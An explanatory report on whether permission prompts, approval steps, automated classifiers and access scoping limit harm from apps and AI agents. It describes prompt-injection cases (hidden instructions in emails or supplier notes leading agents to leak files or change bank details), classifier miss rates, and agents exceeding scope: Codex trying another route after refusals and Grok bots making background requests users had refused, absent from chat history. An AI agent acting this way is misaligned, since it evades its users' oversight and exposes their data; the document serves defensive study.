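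Students who always saw the same style of warning rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start of the experiment but only 55% at the end. Among students who saw varied warnings, the rate fell from 87% to 76%. The 21-point gap at the end probably reflects a difference in attention, since both groups could have learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning. The students saw an average of only 4.7 permission warnings per weekday, so even a few prompts a day can make people careless.

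People may ignore even rare security prompts if they look like other messages. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. Changing how the warnings looked or how people had to respond to them reduced the effect. Vance and colleagues cite an analysis of about 40,000 Android users who received an average of nearly 26 notifications a day.

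### Making developers justify access

In October 2018, Google (2018) announced limits on which apps in its Play store could request access to text messages and call logs. BetaNews' *Google implements new Play Store policies for apps* (2018) quotes the basic rule that only the app a user had chosen as the default for texts or calls could have this access. Developers could apply for exceptions by submitting a form that declared how they used the permission. Bankhead (2019), in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes*, warned that Google would remove apps that requested access if their developers had not submitted the form.

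The number of apps with access to this data fell by 98%, according to *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019* (Ahn, 2020). Ahn, a product manager at Google, says the remaining 2% needed the data for their core function. Google is reporting on its own policy and doesn't say how many apps had been misusing the data, so harm may have fallen by a very different amount. But users probably wouldn't have cut access this much themselves, since they accepted 84% of requests in the study by Bonné and colleagues. A user's refusal also protects only one phone, while Google's decision covers everyone who installs the app from its store.

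The form mostly stopped apps that had no good reason to have the permission. The maker of a messaging app can easily explain why it reads text messages, but the maker of a game probably can't. Google's guidance also describes alternatives that comply with the policy, so some developers could keep a feature without the permission.

Some useful apps lost features, though. XDA Developers' *Google will remove unapproved apps that use call log/SMS permissions* describes two features that could not continue under the policy. Cerberus let people find a lost phone with no internet connection by texting commands to it, and ACR Call Recorder used the call log to match recordings to phone numbers. Tasker successfully appealed, and Google added an exception for task automation apps like it.

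Developers can also distribute Android apps outside Google Play, where the policy doesn't apply. Google's security software blocked 1.9 billion installations of malware from outside the store in 2019, up from 1.6 billion in each of the previous two years, according to WeLiveSecurity (2020). This is weak evidence of displacement, because the software may have become better at detecting malware or been running on more phones.

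### Apps that got data without permission

Apps could sometimes obtain protected data without asking for it. Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019), in *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, ran 88,113 popular apps from Google Play on modified phones. Software tapped and swiped at random in each app for ten minutes while the researchers recorded what data the app sent. They then searched that data for information the app had no permission to read.

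Some apps obtained, without permission, location data or codes that identify a particular phone. Sometimes an app that had permission stored the data where other apps could read it. In other cases, the data was also available from a part of the system that the permission didn't cover. A user who had refused access would have had no way of knowing that the app got the data anyway.

The researchers observed about 60 apps doing this, or fewer than one in a thousand. More than 12,000 contained code that could do it, mostly because they used the same third-party software. The true number of apps that do it is hard to estimate, because ten minutes of random tapping will miss some behaviour and some of the code may never run. Even a few apps can affect many people, as one group of six had at least 17.6 million installations.

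These results show that an unguarded route existed, but not that developers turned to it because users refused permission. To estimate displacement, researchers would have to run the same apps with permission granted and with permission refused, and compare how often the apps used a workaround.

### Did Apple's prompt stop tracking?

Since April 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency system has required iPhone apps to ask users before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the phone withholds its advertising identifier, a code that companies use to recognise the same phone in different apps. Early data suggested that 60 to 95% of users refused.

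*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of 1,759 apps from before and after the change. The newer versions ran on a phone set to refuse all tracking.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that sent the advertising identifier | 26.0% | None |
| Average number of tracking libraries in an app | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Average number of tracking domains an app contacted before the user did anything | 4.0 | 4.7 |
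| Apps that sent the phone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |
| Apps that sent the version of its operating system | 79.9% | 86.9% |

Apple's block on the identifier worked in every app tested. But apps still contained almost as many tracking libraries (ready-made software that can collect data about users) as before, and more apps sent details about the phone. Companies can combine such details to recognise a phone without the identifier, which is called fingerprinting. Apple forbids this. The table doesn't show how much fingerprinting took place, because an app may have an innocent reason to send the phone's model.

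The evidence was clearer in nine apps, which used a company's server to generate a shared identifier. The researchers reported this to Apple in November 2021, but some apps were still retrieving an identifier in February 2022. The same behaviour didn't appear in a small test on a newer version of the operating system.

The policy also favoured companies that already had a lot of data about their own users. Apple's definition of tracking covers combining data from different companies, so it largely leaves out Apple's own advertising. Kollnig and colleagues cite reports that Apple's share of advertising on iPhones grew and that many marketing companies moved spending to Android. *A Big Step Forward?* (2025) cites a study in which 59% of apps used manipulative design to encourage people to accept tracking.

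Fingerprinting could be less harmful than the tracking it replaces, because it identifies people less reliably than Apple's identifier does. In that case *m*, the relative risk of the new route in the earlier formula, would be below one. Kollnig and colleagues also expect smaller data brokers to struggle without the identifier. But fingerprinting is harder for users and researchers to detect, which could make it more harmful. The study didn't measure the total amount of tracking, so it doesn't show which effect was larger.

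### What made the friction effective?

The high refusal rate for Apple's tracking prompt shows that asking users can work. The prompt covered one purpose, and refusing probably rarely disabled a feature the user wanted. By contrast, an Android user who denies a map app access to their location loses part of what the app is for. People can also judge a request better when they can see what the app is doing. Both advantages depend on keeping prompts rare enough for people to read them.

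Even then, users often don't understand what a permission allows or whether an app needs it. Google was in a better position to judge this for text messages and call logs, since it could require developers to explain their requests and apply the same rule to every app. But Google wrongly excluded Tasker at first, so an expert decision maker still needs an appeals process.

The platform has to enforce the decision, whoever makes it. Apple could withhold the advertising identifier because its own software supplied it. Apple had much less control over what companies did on their servers with other details about the phone.

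### Where agents differ from apps

An app's behaviour is largely fixed before anyone installs it. Updates can change it, but a call recorder won't take on unrelated tasks by itself. This is why Google could ask developers to justify an app's access in advance. An AI agent, however, chooses its actions as it works, depending on what the user asks and what it reads.

Michael and Roesner point out that agents can behave differently when given the same task, can take an arbitrary range of actions, and can confuse data with instructions. For example, an agent could use the same permission to read and send email to remind a client about a meeting and, later, to forward a contract to an attacker because of instructions hidden in a message.

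This makes it riskier to reuse an earlier answer, which is how phones keep prompts rare. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) argues that prompts during use suit phones because apps access only a few resources while running. An agent may need many more, and asking about each one would interrupt the work the user wanted to automate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) summarises the review by Michael and Roesner, which covered 21 research proposals as well as the commercial agents. Users often had to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on an automated reviewer whose reasoning they couldn't see.

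An agent's approval step can show the specific action, while a phone prompt typically covers a broad category such as contacts or location. But the experiment with students suggests that users would still pay less attention as the prompts repeated.

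## Do approval steps stop dangerous actions?

Approval steps stop some dangerous actions, but how many depends on what people see and how often. In one experiment, 1,053 software testers approved about six out of seven dangerous commands. People in smaller experiments, who saw fewer requests and more bad ones, stopped roughly half. Many programmers also turn approval prompts off. Automatic checks caught far more of the plainly dangerous commands, but they do badly when the user hasn't made clear what the agent may touch.

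### One dangerous command in a coding session

The large experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic used the results to explain why it was moving Claude Code users from approval prompts to auto mode, where a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions for them. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had an interest in showing that the classifier does better than people.

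A research vendor hired testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command didn't run even if the tester approved it, because only the text had changed.

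The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), so the human check would have added almost nothing to the classifier.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline resembles the habituation that Vance and colleagues found among students installing apps. Some of the decline may be due to differences between testers, since those who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the low average, because testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even at the start.

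The testers also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs and approving the wrong command wouldn't have harmed any customers. A programmer looking after a company's live database might read commands more carefully, and would know better which ones are normal for the project. But that programmer might also have used the agent for months and stopped expecting trouble.

### What users do with real prompts

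In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate doesn't by itself show that they are careless, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests.

The comparison with plans is more informative. Claude can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, so they evidently read them. But a user may reject a harmless plan because they would rather do the task another way, so the two rates don't measure quite the same kind of attention.

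Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without approval. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers the two essentially equivalent because an agent can delete files or send data elsewhere with a short Python script. In addition, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

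Suppose agents attempt 1,000 dangerous commands, spread evenly over sessions. If every session uses approval prompts and people catch 13.6% of the commands, they stop 136. If a quarter of sessions bypass the prompts, 250 commands run without anyone seeing them, and people stop 13.6% of the other 750, which is 102. If broad rules also let through a fifth of those 750, people see only 600 and stop about 82. If each command would do equal harm, the approval step would then prevent about 8% of the total harm.

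The commands are unlikely to be spread so evenly. The loss is smaller if people bypass prompts mostly in throwaway projects, where an agent can't do much damage, and larger if they do so mostly in long sessions, where the agent takes more actions.

Accident reports suggest that bypassing approval steps contributes to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, the user might see a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. Such reports can't show how well prompts work overall, because people seldom report accidents that a prompt prevented.

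### Comparing real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose users had agreed to let the company analyse their data. It used a model to score how much harm the agent's actions did and how explicitly the user had asked for them. By these scores, agents did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

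This comparison uses real work, unlike the experiment, but users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers rely on) themselves, and some users do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand.

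That habit alone could produce the gap. Suppose the two modes are equally safe, and serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions on production systems and 1% of other flagged sessions. If production work makes up 60% of manual sessions and 15% of auto mode sessions, the rates of serious harm will be 6.4% in manual mode and about 2.4% in auto mode.

Looking only at flagged sessions can also skew the comparison. If the safety systems tend to flag harmless sessions in auto mode, perhaps because the classifier blocked something, those sessions lower the percentage without reducing harm. A fairer test would assign users to a mode at random and count serious incidents across all their sessions.

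### How reliable is the automatic check?

The 89% is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100% in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate for either the classifier or the testers in that experiment. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the company's own staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to do something dangerous without permission.

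In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action.

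*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 tasks with a clear aim but unclear limits. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the task allowed. One reason is that Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside the project without review by the classifier, and 36.8% of the actions that changed something were such edits. Among the actions it reviewed, the classifier let through 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

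Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same tasks in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments but doesn't say whose files. The answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but the agent's checker approves deleting a colleague's. The three products' checkers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. Codex blocked a slightly larger share of permitted actions (10%) than of out-of-scope ones (7%).

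The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
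| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The improvement makes sense because, for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the limit appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so a checker could only guess. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reliably help. When the agents redid all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. But the researchers took the limits from the answer key, and real users would have to think of them themselves.

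The Claude Code figures rest on only 24 out-of-scope actions, of which its checker missed 13 in the first run and 16 in the rerun for the table. More importantly, these tests used requests that left out a lot of detail, so they don't contradict Anthropic's 89% for plainly dangerous commands. A person might still be useful in such cases, because someone who asks an agent to delete old files knows whose files they meant. But neither study had people judge the same actions, so nobody knows how many would notice the wrong name in the command.

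False-alarm rates were also higher in independent testing than in Anthropic's own. In a separate set of banking and messaging tasks, Yang and colleagues found that Claude Code's checker blocked about 12% of permitted actions, compared with 0.7% for Codex. Anthropic measured its 0.4% rate on its own engineers' everyday coding, which probably contains far more routine actions.

Anthropic has also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic used Apollo's findings to strengthen the classifier, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. In another evaluation, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran with no permission checks, so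 there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The attackers also hadn't adapted their attacks to the models being tested.

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual prompts. Some of the 89% that the classifier stopped could therefore still happen if a person approves them.

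### Why people did better in other experiments

People stopped a much larger share of unwanted actions in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an experiment Ting Yan ran in August 2026. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions on tasks such as handling email and arranging a trip. Eleven of the actions were necessary, and seven went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

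Participants worked under one of three systems. Those who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the excess actions. In the second, a model let some actions through and asked the participant about the rest. These participants blocked 53.9%. In the third, participants set their own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked 39.6%, or 97 of 245.

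The model in the second system flagged all seven excess actions, so every failure came from a person approving one. Participants approved 46% of these requests. If the system had blocked every action the model flagged, it would have stopped all seven excess actions, but also three of the eleven actions that the tasks required. Asking a person instead allowed most of that required work to go ahead.

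Standing rules did worst because they rarely decided a request in advance. Participants could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the requests arrived, they approved 67% of the excess ones, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. Fewer prompts therefore didn't make these participants stricter. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan couldn't test the cause. The difference between the rules and the model-screened prompts became statistically uncertain after a correction for multiple comparisons.

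An action can go beyond what the user asked for without being dangerous. Among participants who had to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few would mind. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Participants seem to have judged each action by its likely consequences, and some of the approvals counted as failures may have been for actions they were happy with.

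*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the design of the approval prompt matters. The study divided 80 volunteers among four prompt designs and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a prompt that shows only the last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

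| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests stopped | Safe requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The above, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

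With only 20 people per design, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The overall rise from 45% to 76% is less likely to be. But people also refused more of the safe requests as they learned more.

These results are all far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment.

| Experiment | Who decided | Requests each person saw | Share that were bad | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
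| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Varied, sometimes more than 50 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 12 | 50% | 45.0% |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 people from outside software | 18 | 39% | 59.6% |

The number of prompts explains only a small part of the gap. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers stopped just 17%.

The share of bad requests probably matters more. A person who sees several suspicious requests within a few minutes learns to expect them, while someone who has approved forty harmless commands has no reason to expect the next one to be different. High refusal rates would also be hard to keep up in ordinary work. If ten of 1,000 requests were unsafe, a reviewer with the rates in the last row of the table by Hossain and colleagues would stop about eight of them and refuse about 140 safe ones. Most people would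 soon become less strict, and would then presumably miss more of the unsafe requests too.

The wording of the prompts is another likely cause. Yan described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, while Anthropic's testers had to recognise danger in a command. Professional testers should be better at that than most people, so their low score gives no reason to expect ordinary users to do well with the same prompts.

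The participants also had different tasks. In the two smaller experiments, they only had to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task and the prompts interrupted them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people likewise had everyday tasks to complete, using an agent that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed anything wrong.

No experiment has varied these conditions separately, so we don't know how much of the gap each explains. To separate them, researchers could show the same commands to similar programmers, make one request in five bad for some and one in a hundred for others, and give half of each group a plain description of the consequences.

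### What experienced users do instead

Approving each action in advance is only one way to supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people use it less as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so users had to change the setting to approve everything automatically.

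But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of Claude's turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift toward letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Interruptions are a weak substitute for approvals when damage is immediate. A user who sees Claude rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but a user who sees that Claude has deleted a database is too late to stop it. Most interruptions don't seem to be about danger. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical information or correct it (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

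The users with 750 sessions may also have differed from the start. People who trust the agent and dislike clicking through prompts are likely to use it more, so comparing heavy users with new ones can exaggerate how much experience changes their behavior. To measure that change, Anthropic would have to follow the same users from their first session to their 750th.

Programmers' accounts help to explain the figures. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of using an agent. Another said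 they read nothing when they had three hours to deliver some work.

However, 76.6% of survey respondents said they look more closely when an agent wants to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when the request is unexpected. If they do, the overall approval rate understates how carefully people review the requests that matter most. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the commands that should have prompted closer review, and people tend to overestimate their own vigilance. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers, partly through online communities, so their sample may also overrepresent people with strong views about permissions.

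Refusing a request doesn't always stop an agent from pursuing the same goal another way. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and tried a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits that the refusals were meant to set. An agent that can't read one file may reasonably look for the same information elsewhere, unless the user objected to it having that information at all.

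### What approvals cost

The most obvious drawback of approval steps is the time people spend deciding. In Yan's experiment, people who approved all 18 actions spent an average of 142 seconds on them, or about eight seconds each. People using the model-screened system had only ten requests to decide and spent 120 seconds. They spent 50% longer on each request but blocked no more of the excess.

Answering 100 prompts a day takes about 13 minutes at eight seconds each. It would take 55 minutes with the fullest prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested, which took about 33 seconds each. Better prompts are therefore practical only if there are few of them, which is a reason to let software handle the routine requests.

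Waiting for approval often takes longer than the review itself. If an agent asks a question ten minutes after its user leaves for a two-hour meeting, it waits almost two hours for a decision that takes eight seconds. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished pull requests in the morning. The engineer still switches to manual review when Claude comments on colleagues' code. A manager at another company has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

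Auto mode also has drawbacks. At Gusto, it blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Vorwerck presents this as a sign that the classifier works, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

According to Anthropic, auto mode users at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. This is only a correlation, since programmers who adopt a new mode early may already have been more productive, or may do work that divides easily into small changes. Pull requests also range from corrected typos to new products, and somebody has to review the extra ones.

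Anthropic could separate these explanations with data it already has. It made auto mode the default on its individual and Team plans from 14 August 2026 but initially left it optional on the Enterprise plan. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that auto mode has since become the default on every plan. If pull requests rose on the Team plan in late August but not on the Enterprise plan, the new default would be the likely cause. The comparison would have to include everyone on each plan, because people who switched back to manual prompts may do riskier work. The same comparison would show whether serious incidents rose or fell.

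## Do default-deny connectors and manual scoping limit what agents can reach?

Default-deny connectors and manual scoping restrict an agent's access before it starts work, so unlike an approval step, they don't depend on somebody paying attention at the right moment. An agent with no access to a mailbox can't leak the messages in it, even if an attacker controls the agent and nobody is watching. In practice, the limits are often loose. Some business products let staff connect apps without approval, and the smallest permission a service offers may cover far more than the task needs. No study appears to have measured whether incidents fall after an organisation adopts default-deny.

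### Who switches on a connector

Two companies usually control the link between an agent and a work account. The agent's maker decides who can switch on a connector, and the company that holds the data decides who can let an outside program read it. An employee who wants ChatGPT to read a Microsoft 365 mailbox has to meet both companies' requirements.

OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes defaults that vary by plan. In ChatGPT Business, apps (OpenAI's name for connectors) are on by default, so employees can connect any app that an administrator hasn't turned off. New ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with only selected apps on, and administrators generally have to turn on any others. The Business plan therefore has looser defaults, even though a firm using it may have no security team.

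Harmonic Security, which sells software that monitors how staff use AI, describes Enterprise apps as off by default in its *Securing ChatGPT Enterprise Guide*. This doesn't match OpenAI's current description of new workspaces, so an administrator who relied on the guide might not realise that some apps were already available.

Claude's company plans are stricter. An owner has to enable each connector first, and file transfers through connectors stay off until an owner allows them. Staff can request a connector from its directory page. According to Anthropic, this option is on by default on the Team plan but off on Enterprise, where an employee may have to find the right person to ask. Anthropic says an owner can also limit the automatic connection described earlier to selected roles, or to a single team as a trial. xAI's *Grok Business / Enterprise* describes a similar arrangement to Claude's,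 in which administrators add connectors and members then connect their own accounts.

Administrators can also limit what a connector does. In Claude, an organization's owners can let a connector search email but block it from sending any, and individual users can't override this. ChatGPT's administrators can decide in advance whether to allow all new actions an app gains, only those that read data, or none. With the strictest setting, a mail app that gained the ability to send, as Google's Gmail server did, could not send until an administrator approved it. But some ChatGPT apps don't offer these controls.

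None of these limits apply to someone using a private account. Even a free Claude user can add one custom connector to a server that Anthropic hasn't verified. OpenAI and Anthropic let Enterprise customers prevent staff from connecting work accounts to a private ChatGPT or Claude account. Customers have to request OpenAI's restriction from support, and it covers 29 listed apps and leaves existing connections in place. A firm would also need a similar restriction from every other agent maker, so the rules of the company holding the data matter more.

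### What employees can approve in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace

Since August 2025 Microsoft has moved many decisions about outside apps' access to data from employees to administrators. When an outside app asks to read an employee's data, Microsoft's identity system, Entra, applies the organisation's consent policy. Microsoft said it made the first change because employees who let outside apps read files could overexpose the organisation's content, as quoted in Topedia's *Configuring a custom app consent policy in Entra ID using Microsoft Graph* (2025). Employees can still ask an administrator to approve the app.

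| When the change began | Permissions employees can no longer grant alone |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Four, covering files and sites |
| Late October 2025 | 20 more, covering mail, other Exchange data and Teams |
| June 2026 | Eight more, covering Exchange |

The counts come from Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions* and *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions*, and total 32 permissions in less than a year. Employees can still approve less sensitive permissions. Another policy, also on by default, lets them approve popular mail programs, including Apple Mail, Spark and Thunderbird (*Manage App Consent Policies*, 2026). Without that exception, many people would have to ask an administrator before reading their email on a phone.

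Microsoft's *Upcoming secure-by-default changes for Exchange APIs* (2026) confirms that existing consents stay valid under the new policy and that organisations with their own consent policies see no change. Suppose staff at one firm have already connected 400 apps to their mailboxes and would have added another 100 over the next year. If administrators approve none of the new ones, the firm ends the year with 400 connected apps instead of 500, so its exposure is only a fifth lower than it would have been. Safer cloud defaults similarly did little for old storage buckets.

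Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, quotes Microsoft documentation stating that users can, by default, give an app access to their mailbox. Microsoft's notices contradict this for organisations on its managed policy, but it may still be true where an administrator chose a looser policy years ago. Heaton, whose consultancy sells reviews of these settings, advises checking the list of connected apps. This is sensible under either policy, since changing the policy doesn't remove apps that are already connected.

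Google Workspace administrators can restrict Gmail and Drive so that only apps they trust can connect. According to Heaton, this also cuts off untrusted apps that employees have already connected. Google's restriction therefore takes effect much faster than Microsoft's new default. But it can break something a team relies on, so Heaton recommends reviewing the connected apps first.

| Product | What an administrator has to do | What an employee can do alone |
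|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Business | Nothing, because apps start switched on | Connect an app, if the service holding the data allows it |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Switch on most apps outside the starting set | Connect an app that is on and open to their role |
| Claude Team and Enterprise | Enable each connector | Sign in to an enabled connector |
| Microsoft 365, managed policy | Approve most outside apps that want files, mail or Teams content | Approve less sensitive permissions and popular mail programs |
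| Google Workspace | Restrict a service to keep untrusted apps out | Depends on that restriction |

### Microsoft's rules for its own staff

Microsoft applies a stricter version of default-deny to the MCP servers its own employees use. Reviewers check a server before it joins the approved list. When an agent later connects, its software compares the server's tool descriptions with the version reviewers approved and blocks the call if they differ. This second check addresses the silent changes that Kraishan found in the public registry.

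Agents also ask before they write, delete or change settings, and they use short-lived credentials that cover only the task. Microsoft recommends that remote servers sit behind a gateway that verifies callers and records their requests. If something goes wrong, administrators can block destructive actions while letting the agent read.

Parts of the system are unfinished. Microsoft's stated ideal is to detect unknown servers automatically and block them until someone has reviewed them. For now, it relies more on asking employees to register servers than on blocking them. An employee who connects to an unapproved server gets what Microsoft calls a "friendly nudge" and a link to register it. Few other companies could copy even the finished parts, which need staff to review servers, maintain the list and answer alerts.

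### When the task needs one folder

Suppose a small firm wants an agent to read supplier invoices and list what is due. The bookkeeper keeps the invoices in one folder, which holds 300 of the mailbox's 20,000 messages. Gmail has no scope for a single folder, so the narrowest scope that lets the agent read the invoices also lets it read the rest of the mailbox. A ready-made connector may also request permission to send mail.

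A bookkeeper can study the scopes for an hour and still grant the same access as someone who clicked Allow without reading, because the only other choice is to refuse and do the work by hand. This lack of a narrower option may partly explain why 74% of organisations in the survey cited earlier had given agents more privileges than they needed.

The agent's own settings are more useful for restricting sending than for restricting access to folders. A Claude owner can block the sending tool. ChatGPT's controls for Google Drive can exclude a whole shared drive but not a folder or a file. For Outlook, an Enterprise administrator can exclude emails with certain sensitivity labels, but the agent can still read unlabelled messages. These limits also apply only inside the agent's product, so if the firm granted a scope that includes sending, anyone who stole the token could send mail regardless of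 the settings in Claude or ChatGPT.

Microsoft's consent screen has a similar problem. An administrator reviewing ChatGPT's request in Entra has to accept every permission listed or cancel, and one request may cover several apps. To narrow the request, the administrator first has to go back to ChatGPT and turn off every action that needs the unwanted permission.

The bookkeeper can work around this with a mail rule that copies each new invoice to a separate mailbox, and the firm can connect the agent only to that one. The scope still covers a whole mailbox, but that mailbox contains only invoices.

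| Access | Messages the agent can read | Can it email them to someone? |
|---|---|---|
| Main mailbox, reading and sending | 20,000 | Yes |
| Main mailbox, reading only | 20,000 | No |
| Separate invoice mailbox, reading only | 300 | No |

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that an attacker takes over the agent and leaks every message the agent can read, and that each leaked message costs the firm $5. With the main mailbox, the expected loss is 0.02 × 20,000 × $5 = $2,000 a year. With the separate mailbox, it is $30. The attack is just as likely, but the loss it causes is more than 98% smaller. If a person checked every action on the main mailbox and stopped three-quarters of the leaks, which is about the best result in the experiments on approval prompts, the expected loss would still be $500 a year. Real losses aren't proportional to the number of messages, since one contract may matter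 more than a thousand newsletters, but that contract wouldn't be in the invoice mailbox.

Narrow access doesn't make the agent's work more reliable. Heaton describes a phishing email with hidden instructions for an assistant that was summarising messages. The instructions were to add an urgent task to change a supplier's bank details. An agent that reads only invoices could still be tricked this way, and the bookkeeper might then pay the attacker. The firm would need a separate rule, such as phoning the supplier before changing any bank details.

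### What agents do when nobody is watching

Scopes matter most when an agent works unprompted. In November 2026 NewCore, which sells a product that controls agents' access, published a test of xAI's assistant Grok Bot. Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) reports that NewCore researcher Ido Hoorvitch worries that the assistant acts in the background without anyone's approval.

Heaton reports that over five days, two bots on employees' accounts made 31 requests to calendars, email, Slack, GitHub and Notion while nobody was talking to them, sometimes with the laptop closed. One employee had refused a morning check-in four times, but the bot made its requests anyway, and its chat history did not show them. The bots got no data because NewCore's system held every request until the owner approved it, and the owners approved none.

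xAI told NewCore that these background check-ins were a built-in feature. It added a switch that lets administrators turn them off, but they are on by default. All 31 requests were attempts to read, though the same connections could also send email and change calendar entries. An employee who granted that access for use during conversations had in effect granted it around the clock.

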